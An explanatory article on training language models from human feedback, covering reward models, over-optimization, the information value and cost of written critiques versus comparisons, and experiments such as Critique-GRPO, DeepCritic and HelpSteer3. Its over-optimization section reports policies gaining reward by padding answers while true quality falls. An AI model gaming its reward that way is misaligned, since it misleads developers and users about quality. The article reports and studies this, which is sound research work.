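# Detailed critiques and context-window limits in human feedback for language models

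## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of the text it writes. The model first learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. A token is the unit in which such models read and write, on average about three quarters of an English word. This makes the model fluent without making it useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, pointed out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

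Nobody can write a formula for "helpful", but people can tell which of two answers is better. Lambert observes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that they find this far easier than writing a good answer themselves. RLHF uses this ability. It needs labellers, people whom a developer pays to judge, rate, edit or criticise a model's outputs, and a way to turn their judgements into something that can adjust the policy, as the language model under training is usually called.

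### One prompt through four steps

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) developed the procedure for summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and Ouyang and colleagues then applied it to a general assistant. Both groups first fine-tuned a model on good answers written by people, so that it had some idea of the task. They then followed four steps: sample answers, collect comparisons, fit a reward model, and train the policy against it. A prompt from *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on the subject can illustrate all four: explain in one sentence why the sky is blue.

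The policy answers the prompt twice. It picks each token partly at random, so the two answers differ. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter the short, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the long ones. Answer B says the colour comes from how light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff", and adds that it is basically physics.

In a pairwise comparison, a labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. The dataset records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Stiennon and colleagues published 64,832 comparisons of summaries. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts and had labellers rank four to nine answers to each, which gave several comparisons per prompt. Labellers often disagree. Any two made the same choice about 73% of the time for InstructGPT and 72% for the summaries.

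Next, the developers fit a reward model, a model that predicts such judgements. They take the fine-tuned language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number for a whole answer, the scalar reward r. But the labeller never gave a number, only a choice. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952:

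P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A's lead grows. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Training then looks for the scores under which the labellers' actual choices are most probable, which means making this loss small, on average, over all comparisons:

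loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose that before training, the reward model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.7. The difference is −0.5, so the model puts the probability P that a labeller picks A at only 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. A training step lowers the loss by raising A's score and lowering B's. The slope of the loss with respect to each score has size 1 − P, here 0.62, so the scores change less as the prediction improves. After many comparisons, A might score 1.4 and B −0.6. The difference is then 2, the probability 0.88 and the loss 0.13. The remaining 0.12 is the probability that a labeller picks B. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation and not a law of nature, which seems right because the model assumes that one number per answer can account for everybody's choices.

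In the fourth step the labellers drop out. The policy writes a new answer to the sky prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used here carried no human labels at all. The score arrives once, for the whole answer, and nothing in it marks which words earned it. Developers also subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with:

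reward = r(answer) − β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π is the probability that the policy writes this answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model writes it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05. If the policy is twenty times as likely as the starting model to write an answer that scores 1.4, the penalty is 0.05 × log 20, or about 0.15, which lowers the score to 1.25. The average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model.

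Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that one can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The loss has the same form as the reward model's, but it replaces the scores with the log ratio of the policy's probabilities to the starting model's.

Training on people's choices between answers can improve a model a lot. In the summary experiments, people preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate such references, the figure was 43%. Labellers likewise preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. These results are evidence against the view that RLHF needs written criticism, since the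 training signal behind them contained none.

### Over-optimization

A reward model imitates labellers' preferences imperfectly, having learned them from a limited number of examples. The largest reward model that Stiennon and colleagues tested on edited summaries was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. A policy trained against such a model can gain reward by padding its output. Over-optimization is the point in training after which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

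Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early reward model, holding each one less tightly to the starting model than the last, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to what people preferred.

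To measure the effect closely with people would take a very large number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a 6-billion-parameter reward model play the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and policies trained against the smaller models. The "gold" score, the one from the stand-in human, rose and then fell along a curve that they could fit:

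gold score = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants for a given reward model. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. The penalty for straying was less help than one might hope. In these runs it acted like stopping early, and at any given distance from the starting model it bought no extra quality, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Doing without a separate reward model is no escape either: *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits direct methods, with the win rate as judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

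If the reward model is the weak point, one can try to mend it with more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much that buys. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain over the starting policy grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

They derived this formula from a simplified model of the problem, then tested it using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human labellers, up to 300,000 comparisons, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. Because it depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, going from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a quarter. Letting the policy move further without more data adds nothing and risks over-optimization. The labels came from a model, so human data may behave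 somewhat differently. The result covers only comparisons, so it does not show that another kind of feedback would do better, but it does give a developer who already has a hundred thousand comparisons a reason to wonder whether labellers should spend their time making more.

### Critiques and the context window

The labeller who preferred answer A could have written down their reasons. A note on answer B might read, "This answer lacks a mechanism. It has 'the atmosphere and stuff' where it should explain the scattering of blue light." Such a note is a critique, a written statement of what is wrong or right with an answer. A person or a model could then write a better version of B that keeps its casual tone and explains the scattering. The new version is a refinement, an answer based on an earlier one, with or without a critique of it.

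Standard RLHF uses no critiques, because the loss above takes only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In the summary project, labellers wrote out what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post, because this brought ambiguities to light. They then marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were of their choice, and their website had space for an explanation. The loss used only which summary they preferred. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers note whether an answer made up facts or failed to follow the instruction, but the reward model's loss again used only the ranking. The extra thinking may well lead to better choices. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists written critiques among the alternatives to pairwise comparison and describes these alternatives as a richer signal that is harder to collect and "not often used extensively in practice".

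Detailed critiques are difficult to use partly because somebody has to write them and partly because a model has to read them. Every language model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, input and output together. A chat model reads a whole conversation as a single sequence of tokens, so a critique has to fit in the window alongside the instructions, the earlier turns and the answer in progress.

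The models in the summary project had a context window of 2,048 tokens. Stiennon and colleagues excluded posts longer than 512 tokens, so that the rest would fit, and aimed for summaries of fewer than 48. A reward model scores one summary at a time, so a comparison never requires much more than 560 tokens at once. If a labeller writes a 300-word critique, about 400 tokens, and a model has to produce a refinement from it, the post, the first summary, the critique and the new summary come to about 1,000 tokens, half the window. The critique alone is more than eight times as long as the summary it criticises. Context windows have grown many times over since 2020, but so have the documents and answers that people want judged.

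Critiques can be used to train both the policy and the reward model, and Stiennon and colleagues proposed that labellers' explanations could help to improve both. When critiques are used to train the policy, a model reads the prompt, the first answer and the critique, and writes a refinement. The policy then learns to give an answer like the refinement when it sees only the prompt. The reward model can learn from the labeller's reasons as well as the choice, for instance by writing out an answer's faults before scoring it. The policy still receives a number from the reward model, but that number is based on more than which answer the labeller preferred. In both cases, the critique may come from a person or another model.

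Both routes take more work than clicking on the better answer. The comparisons for the summary project already took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and a labeller who writes three hundred words about each answer will get through far fewer of them. A long critique contains more information than a choice, but whether to ask for one also depends on whether the extra information justifies the time needed to write it and the tokens needed to hold it.

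## What a comparison tells a model and what a written critique adds

A labeller who compares two answers gives one of two verdicts. Information theory measures how far a message narrows down the possibilities, in units called bits. A single comparison carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and less when the verdict is easy to predict. In the sky example, the trained reward model gave answer A a 0.88 probability of being preferred. At those odds, the labeller's choice carries only 0.53 bits on average.

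Labellers also make mistakes. Suppose that a quarter of all labels are wrong at random. The information left in each label is one bit minus the entropy of the error, which measures the uncertainty that the mistakes bring back:

1 − H(0.25) = 1 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.19 bits

It takes more than five such labels to match one reliable label. The InstructGPT labellers probably did better. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If they all erred independently and equally often, about 16% of their labels were wrong, and each label carried about 0.36 bits of information. Some of their disagreements were presumably differences of taste, which this calculation treats as errors.

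A ranking carries more information than a single comparison. Four answers can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so a full ranking carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. It covers six pairs but carries less than six bits because the results for some pairs follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. According to *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), rankings are about as easy to collect as comparisons, but neither records how strongly the labeller preferred an answer or why.

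A written critique can hold far more information than a comparison, which holds at most one bit. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can hold up to 16.6 bits, so a critique of 100 tokens can hold up to 1,660. The 64,832 comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues published hold at most 8 kilobytes in total, about the size of a three-page plain text file, but this does not show that three pages of critiques could replace them.

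Grammar makes many of the tokens in a critique predictable, and much of the rest only reflects a choice of wording. "The third paragraph is wrong" and "there is a mistake in paragraph three" call for the same revision. A fairer count starts from the number of different revisions a critique could call for. If the fault could lie in any of eight sentences, naming the sentence provides 3 bits. Picking one of sixteen kinds of fault adds another 4. The information in a suggested repair is harder to count because nobody can list all the possible repairs. A critique of 100 tokens may well contain ten or twenty useful bits rather than 1,660.

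The training method determines how many of those bits reach the policy. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges the methods along a "compression spectrum". At one end, the model trains with access to the full critique. At the other, developers reduce the critique to a single scalar and lose everything else in it.

The value of a critique also depends on what the model reading it could have worked out alone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large and a small model revised faulty answers with and without outside feedback. On the naturalistic examples, the large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without feedback and 89% with it, while the small model went from 26% to 53%. The feedback helped the small model more, which could predict less of it, as information theory would suggest.

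### Credit assignment

Suppose a user asks why the Moon has phases, and the policy writes four paragraphs. It begins by correctly explaining that the Moon reflects sunlight and that the Sun always lights half of it. The third paragraph wrongly claims that the Earth's shadow covers the rest of the Moon during a crescent. The last correctly gives the time between full moons as 29.5 days. A labeller compares this answer with a shorter, error-free one and prefers the shorter one.

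The label applies to the whole text, so it doesn't show whether the long answer lost because of the shadow, its length, its tone or the figure of 29.5 days. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of an output is to blame. A reward model can solve it from comparisons, but only statistically. If answers that mention the Earth's shadow lose more often than similar answers that don't, their scores will fall. This requires many pairs in which only one answer mentions the shadow and the two differ little otherwise.

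The same problem occurs when the policy trains against the score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, samples several answers to a question and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. It applies the difference to every token of the answer. If the Moon answer scores below average, its three sound paragraphs become less probable along with the false one, and it takes many more samples for the policy to learn to distinguish them.

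A critique could read: "In the third paragraph, the Earth's shadow does not cause the crescent. It reaches the Moon only during a lunar eclipse. During a crescent, most of the lit half faces away from us. Replace the sentence about the shadow with this explanation." This critique gives the location of the error, the reason it is wrong, and a correction. Critiques can treat strengths similarly. *LongDPO* (2025) describes a method for training models to write long texts. In its template, a critic explains why the better of two texts scores higher, may quote a passage from it as an example, and adds a short writing suggestion.

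In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much locating an error reduces the number of attempts needed to solve an idealized problem. The problem takes L steps, each step has |S| options, and only one sequence is right. A model that learns only whether a complete attempt succeeded may have to try nearly all |S|^L sequences. If a critique identifies the first wrong step, the model can keep everything before it and vary only that step, which takes at most about |S| × L attempts. If the critique also supplies the right step, about L attempts are enough. With six steps and ten options per step, the limits are about a million attempts with no critique, sixty when the critique locates the error, and six when it also corrects it.

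The real savings must be much smaller, because a trained language model does not search at random, most problems have more than one good solution, and the calculation assumes a critique that is never wrong. Still, the calculation suggests that a few words about where an answer first goes wrong can be more useful than a long general assessment.

### Why critiques grow long

A critique must give the location of each flaw and the reason it is a flaw, and usually a repair, so critiques get longer as flaws increase. They also get longer when there are more requirements to check. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to build web pages, criticise them from their source code and then rebuild them. Its critiques include advice on repairs and a verdict on every explicit requirement, with between five and six requirements per task on average.

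Proving each flaw can take up even more space. If the Moon answer had put 92.5 days between full moons, "29.5, not 92.5" would be enough. To show that a line of algebra does not follow, a critic has to redo the algebra. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a solution to the problem of finding the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. One step in the solution is the claim that if the sum is y², then y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model approved this step in two sentences, while the critic that Yang and colleagues had trained rejected it after more than two hundred words of working.

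Critiques may also need more detail as the policy improves, because the obvious mistakes disappear first. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) studied a critic trained alongside the policy it criticised. As the policy's failures became subtler, the critiques became more precise. In the middle and late phases of training, the policy's next attempt fixed the fault named in the critique in more than 90% of cases, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

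### Three levels of detail

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether detail helps. They used mathematics problems with known answers, so a program could check every result and no labeller took part. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small open model, with GRPO, rewarding a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0. Its accuracy on held-out problems stopped rising after about 120 steps, and training on eight times as many problems made hardly any difference. It still got about 29% of the training questions wrong in all four attempts.

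Zhang and colleagues then gave the model back its failed answers with one of three kinds of critique. The shortest was a bare verdict, "The generated solution is incorrect." The next added the correct answer, for example 7/25. The fullest was a step-by-step review of the solution by OpenAI's GPT-4o, ending with a verdict. They repeated the test on two other models. The table gives the share of failed questions for which at least one refinement was correct.

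| Model after GRPO | Questions failed in all four attempts | Corrected: verdict only | Corrected: verdict and correct answer | Corrected: step-by-step critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.07% | 7.05% | 6.88% | 55.37% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.18% | 11.21% | 12.23% | 66.96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.75% | 8.67% | 10.67% | 20.00% |

These differences are large. Adding the correct answer alone to the verdict barely helped, which is surprising, since a model could have copied it out. The model evidently did not know how to reach the answer, and the step-by-step critiques often showed it how. In the sample that Zhang and colleagues print, GPT-4o gives the correct method and result as well as criticism, so part of the benefit may come from tutoring rather than from diagnosing errors. GPT-4o produced a usable critique for only 50% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model.

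Zhang and colleagues developed a training method, Critique-GRPO, to turn refinements into lasting improvement. The policy answers each question several times. If every answer is wrong, it reads critiques of its answers and writes refinements. One refinement joins the group for every seven original answers, with a correct one chosen if there is any. The usual GRPO update follows, with extra weight on words in the refinement that the policy would have been unlikely to write. The update uses the refinement and its reward of 0 or 1, but not the critique, which serves only to help the policy write the refinement.

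Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 41.18% on eight tests in mathematics, science and general knowledge after plain GRPO. Critique-GRPO raised this to 44.62% with right-or-wrong verdicts alone, 45.30% with the correct answer added, and 47.08% with step-by-step critiques. The stronger Qwen3-8B averaged 63.75% after plain GRPO, and 66.03%, 66.29% and 68.26% with the same three kinds of feedback.

Each increase in detail improved results, but more than half of the improvement came with a seven-token verdict. The verdict gave the model a second attempt at each hard question and a chance to learn from any attempt that succeeded, though it contained no information beyond the reward of 0. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the step-by-step text raised the score by a further 2.5 points over the verdict alone.

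Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. Removing the penalty for straying from the starting model raised the average by 1.5 points, training on refinements based on critiques added 0.6, picking the better refinements added 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely words added 3.1. The last two parts need refinements to work on, so critiques deserve some credit for those gains too. Even so, the text of the critiques explains less of the result than it first appears from the averages.

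The method may not work as well on other kinds of task. Meng and colleagues adapted Critique-GRPO to generating web pages so they could compare it with their own system. It raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on WebRise, a benchmark of interactive pages, from 30.2 to 34.6, but accuracy on another benchmark, WebGen-Bench, fell from 23.5% to 17.6%. They may not have got the best results possible from a competing method, but a drop of that size is a reason for caution.

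### Shallow and deliberate critiques

Critique-GRPO depends on a critic that can find the errors, and in *DeepCritic*, Yang and colleagues studied what makes a critic better at this. They noticed that a model asked to criticise a whole solution in one pass tends to repeat each step and approve it. So they had a 72-billion-parameter model assess one step at a time, then assess it again by either checking the step in a different way or criticising its own first critique. They merged the two assessments into one long critique and kept only solutions for which the second assessment agreed with human labels on every step.

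In the retained data, the first look missed 565 of 4,100 wrong steps, which the second look caught. The first look also wrongly rejected 738 of about 23,700 sound steps. Because the data were selected, these figures do not measure how often a second look helps in general, but they do show that the extra text contained a check that the short critique had skipped.

Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4,500 of these long critiques. They measured it by an F1 score, which combines accuracy at locating the first error in wrong solutions with accuracy at accepting correct ones. The model's average F1 over six test sets rose from 34.1 to 54.1. Reinforcement learning on 40,700 human-labelled examples then raised it to 67.1, compared with 58.2 for GPT-4o.

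Models then used the critiques to correct their own solutions. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model initially got 74.0% right. With shallow critiques from an untrained copy of itself, it fell to 72.2%, because its revisions made 2.6% of the answers wrong and corrected only 0.8%. With the trained critic's critiques, it rose to 77.2%. Those critiques also helped a 72-billion-parameter model, ten times the size of the critic, improve from 77.0% to 82.0%.

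Training had made the critic more accurate as well as more thorough, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. Another critic in the same experiment brought the smaller model to 80.0%, but it often ignored the instruction to stop at the first error and solved the whole problem, so the model revising the answer could read the solution in the critique. Researchers studying critiques of mathematics have to rule this out before attributing an improvement to the criticism.

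Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, did try to hide the answers. A model tried each problem up to ten times, with feedback after every failure. The feedback was either the sentence "The answer is wrong!", the model's own analysis of its error, or an analysis by GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model. Both models had the correct answer and, for some tests, a full solution when they wrote their analyses. A filter masked the final answer wherever it appeared in the feedback.

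With GPT-4.1 mini's analysis, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, 26.7 percentage points more than with the verdict alone. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its score was 10.6 points higher with the analysis, at 96.5%. The model had the same number of attempts either way, so extra attempts cannot explain the difference.

Still, none of the models did as well as the feedback should have allowed. On the AIME problems, even the best was 15% to 25% below the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues estimated for a model that used all the feedback. They examined the errors that remained after ten attempts and found that in most cases the feedback was clear and accurate, but the model had failed to act on it. A longer critique would probably not have fixed those errors.

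### Length and content

Few experiments vary the length of the critique itself. In one that did, Zhang and colleagues had the critic write both step-by-step critiques, which averaged 683 tokens, and highly detailed ones of about 2,079 tokens. The average score after training was 47.08% with the shorter critiques and 46.00% with the longer ones. They suggest that the longer text made it harder for the policy to pick out the critical information. The drop is small and uneven, with gains on two of the eight tests, so it is weak evidence that long critiques do harm and better evidence that tripling the length did not help.

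The results for web pages point the other way. When Meng and colleagues sorted their system's critiques by length, the rebuilt pages scored 38.5 on average after the shortest critiques and 54.0 after the longest. The pattern was weaker or irregular with critics they had trained towards other objectives. They present the finding as descriptive because they did not control the length of the critiques. Pages that received long critiques may also have been easier to improve.

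The comparison of training schemes is more informative about critiques themselves. A version of the system that learned to rebuild pages without critiques scored 40.0 on WebRise and 26.7% on WebGen-Bench. With critiques, it scored 41.5 and 38.9%, so the benefit was large on WebGen-Bench but hardly present on WebRise.

A critique's specific content seems to matter more than length. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small model rewrote its answers, a teacher model that could see a critique scored the rewrites, and the small model learned from those scores. Replacing the specific critique with generic feedback lowered the small model's average across six benchmarks by 1.78 points, although its answers stayed about the same length.

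Shorter critiques need not be worse, either. *CriticEval* (2024) had GPT-4 grade critiques against concise, human-written ones. Models that act as judges tend to favour longer texts, but GPT-4 showed no sign of this when it had these references.

A detailed critique can also be accurate but of little use. In the Moon answer, three accurate remarks about commas would make the critique longer without correcting the claim about the Earth's shadow. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes feedback that identifies a real weakness too abstractly for the model to act on, and feedback that is easy to follow but leads only to superficial edits. In its experiments on writing tasks, larger models gained more than smaller ones from the same critiques, but critiques from a larger critic did not reliably lead to better revisions.

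Errors in critiques are the more serious risk. When Zhang and colleagues swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the conclusions of their critiques, training became unstable and performance fell. AI critics also report faults that don't exist, and they can reach the right verdict through bad reasoning. Yang and colleagues' reinforcement learning would not have discouraged such reasoning, because it rewarded only the final judgement.

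The long critique of the perfect-square problem shows how hard such errors are to spot. The critic writes the sum as 4x + 12 = y², where x is the smallest of the four integers. It correctly finds that y must be even, so y = 2k and x = k² − 3, but then concludes that y − 2 and y + 2 need not be divisible by 4. The problem asks for even integers, and if x is even, k must be odd, which makes y − 2 and y + 2 multiples of 4. For example, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36 gives y = 6, so y − 2 = 4 and y + 2 = 8.

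One could fault the original step for leaving out this proof, but the claim the critic rejected is true. The critique does not account for one word of the question, and a reader has to follow more than two hundred words of mostly correct algebra to find that error.

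## What detailed critiques cost to collect

A labeller does much of the work before starting to write a critique. For the Moon answer, they read the question, any sources that came with it, and the four paragraphs. They check whatever they don't already know, such as the cause of a crescent or the length of the lunar month. This is how they find the flaw in the third paragraph. They then write down what is wrong and why, and a reviewer reads the critique and may send it back.

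A comparison requires the same reading and checking as a critique, but for two answers instead of one. The labeller doesn't have to write anything, and the review is quicker because there is only a choice to check. The labeller can also stop sooner. If only one answer gives the Earth's shadow as the cause, the labeller may be able to choose without looking up the 29.5 days. For a critique, the labeller must check the whole answer to list its faults.

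*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time labellers need to add highlights and reasons to a simple comparison. The labellers compared pairs of long answers to difficult questions about documents such as news articles and research papers. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds per pair. When they also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, it took 455 seconds, or 9% longer, so they spent nearly all of the time reading and deciding.

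The 9% is probably too low for written critiques. The labellers made about ten highlights and ticked about forty boxes per pair, so the extra 36 seconds come to less than four seconds per highlight. They must have done much of the marking while they read. They also ticked reasons from a ready-made list of 39, which is faster than writing a paragraph about each answer. CH-Wang and colleagues compiled that list from a pilot study in which three other labellers explained each highlight in a phrase or a sentence.

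### HelpSteer3

NVIDIA collected written critiques from more than 7,000 labellers in over 80 countries for *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The data company Scale AI recruited labellers for general questions, science and coding, and another company, Translated, recruited them for 13 languages other than English. Those who judged science or code needed a relevant qualification, such as a degree or experience as a software engineer. Labellers could check facts on the internet but could not use language models.

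Each labeller read two answers to the same prompt and wrote a critique of each. Labellers could revise both critiques before submitting them, which kept them from being too harsh about minor faults. Each critique began with a verdict on a five-step scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful" and then gave reasons, in 50 to 250 words altogether. Most labellers seem to have stayed near the lower limit, since the average critique had 438 characters, or about 75 words. Critiques of code were longer, averaging 519 characters, because labellers could point to concrete problems.

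Three to five labellers criticised each answer. Wang and colleagues noticed that a verdict that stood apart from the others was usually mistaken, so they kept only the three critiques whose verdicts were closest and left up to two unused. If even the closest three disagreed widely, they dropped the task. This left three critiques for each of 81,642 answers, about 245,000 in all.

A separate group of labellers edited answers to follow the critiques. They skipped answers that most labellers had called perfect and those so poor that they needed rewriting from scratch. This produced 14,461 edited answers for training. In the early stages, editors often ignored the critiques and changed whatever they themselves disliked. The researchers looked into these disagreements and found that the critics were right much more often than the editors, who had a reason to overlook faults that would take a lot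 of work to fix. The bad edits shortened answers by an average of 122 characters, and deleting text is easier than writing it. Editors had to redo these tasks. The researchers kept 3,274 of the bad edits and paired each with a good one to train a model to tell them apart.

They then trained one 70-billion-parameter model to write critiques and another to edit answers using those critiques. They tested the pair on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions from real users. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, a strong open model at the time.

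| How the model's first answer was revised | Arena Hard score |
|---|---|
| No revision | 85.0 |
| The model criticises and edits its own answer | 84.6 |
| Trained critic, but the model edits its own answer | 85.4 |
| Trained editor, no critique | 84.5 |
| Trained critic and trained editor | 86.4 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning for the editor | 87.0 |

The fourth and fifth rows are the best test of the critiques, since the two editors learned from the same edits. The editor with access to critiques scored 1.9 points higher, but each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. On AlpacaEval, a set of easier questions, the editor without critiques did better, scoring 67.4 compared with 64.4.

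Weaker models gained much more from the full system. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rose from 62.4 to 74.8, and Google's Gemma-2-27B from 47.5 to 76.2. The Nemotron model also improved further with more computation. It scored 91.0 with eight first answers per question, sixteen useful critiques of each, and a reward model to pick the best result. Picking the best of sixteen unedited answers, which used about as many tokens, gave 88.5. Using a newer model to pick the best result raised the score to 92.7, slightly above the 92.3 of DeepSeek R1, a leading reasoning model in March 2025. In a small check, human judges rated this system's answer better for 16 prompts, worse for 7 and about the same for 21.

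NVIDIA also collected comparisons of answers to the same prompts, so the two kinds of feedback can be compared. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), labellers chose the better of two answers, marked how much better it was, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. The standard reward models learned only from the choices and their strength. Reinforcement learning with the best of these models raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score on Arena Hard from 62.4 to 87.0, about twice the gain from the critic and editor.

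This isn't a fair test, because the critic and editor left the model itself unchanged. *HelpSteer3* reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct reached 88.8 when trained on the output of the paper's largest system, but that system also used a reward model to choose among its answers. The critiques may have added something, but comparisons could have provided most of the improvement.

### Published times and prices

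Scale AI sets its labellers' pay by project, expertise and local cost of living, so there is no single rate for a critique. In *RL4F* (2023), Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues gave the expense of human critiques as a reason to train models to write them. Prices for comparisons are easier to find. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, a small trained team spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each comparison, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) puts the labour cost of commissioning a typical human comparison at $1.30 to $1.55, compared with one or two cents for a synthetic pair with an AI label. Labellers who rated and compared answers for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) earned $15 an hour on average.

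Reported times for written feedback are scarcer and mostly concern short comments. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), labellers took a median of 82 seconds per example. Their comments averaged 56.5 characters, or about ten words, which is about an eighth of the length of a HelpSteer3 critique.

Expert review costs far more per hour. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge legal documents written by a language model. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, while scoring one document against a rubric, a written list of criteria, took 4.73 minutes. Like writing a critique, rubric scoring requires the labeller to look for particular strengths and faults. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $125 an hour for those recruited through a data company and $1,000 an hour for those at large law firms. Many of the lawyers worked for free, so these rates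 are estimates of what their time was worth, not records of payment. At these rates, the 3,069 judgements were worth $48,500, or about $16 each.

The lawyers also identified the document that the model had written to a higher standard more often when they compared documents (66.9%) than when they scored them with a rubric (54.2%). Some of the comparisons' speed and accuracy may have come from using length as a shortcut, since the better documents were usually longer. In a follow-up test, about two thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length.

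Labellers' pay is only part of what a developer spends. Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract for comparisons at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The developer can expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of later ones, while both sides work out what they want. Critiques add to this overhead because the developer has to specify what a good critique contains and check whether the labellers' critiques contain it.

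### What $15,000 buys

Suppose a developer has $15,000 for labellers and pays them $15 an hour, enough for 1,000 hours of work. The hourly rate is an assumption taken from *Artificial Hivemind* and leaves out vendors' fees and review. CH-Wang and colleagues measured the first two times in the table for long answers. The last two add writing time, assuming a labeller composes 15 words a minute.

| Work on each pair of answers | Time per pair | Cost per pair | Pairs for $15,000 |
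|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 419 s | $1.75 | 8,600 |
| Choose, and mark faults with tick boxes | 455 s | $1.90 | 7,900 |
| Choose, and write 75 words on each answer | 1,019 s (assumed) | $4.25 | 3,500 |
| Choose, and write 300 words on each answer | 2,819 s (assumed) | $11.75 | 1,300 |

The developer can collect either 8,600 choices alone, or 3,500 choices with 7,000 critiques of typical HelpSteer3 length. If labellers write 30 words a minute instead of 15, the 3,500 choices rise to about 5,000. If three people judge every pair, as in HelpSteer3 after filtering, all the figures fall by two thirds.

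Critiques seem to add relatively little to the labour cost here because the answers take so long to judge. If the answers were short and a choice took only 30 seconds, writing 75 words on each answer would make the work 21 times as long, rather than 2.4 times. At the prices in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, $15,000 would buy between 21,000 and 150,000 comparisons. On labour costs alone, it therefore makes more sense to ask for critiques of answers that labellers have to study closely anyway.

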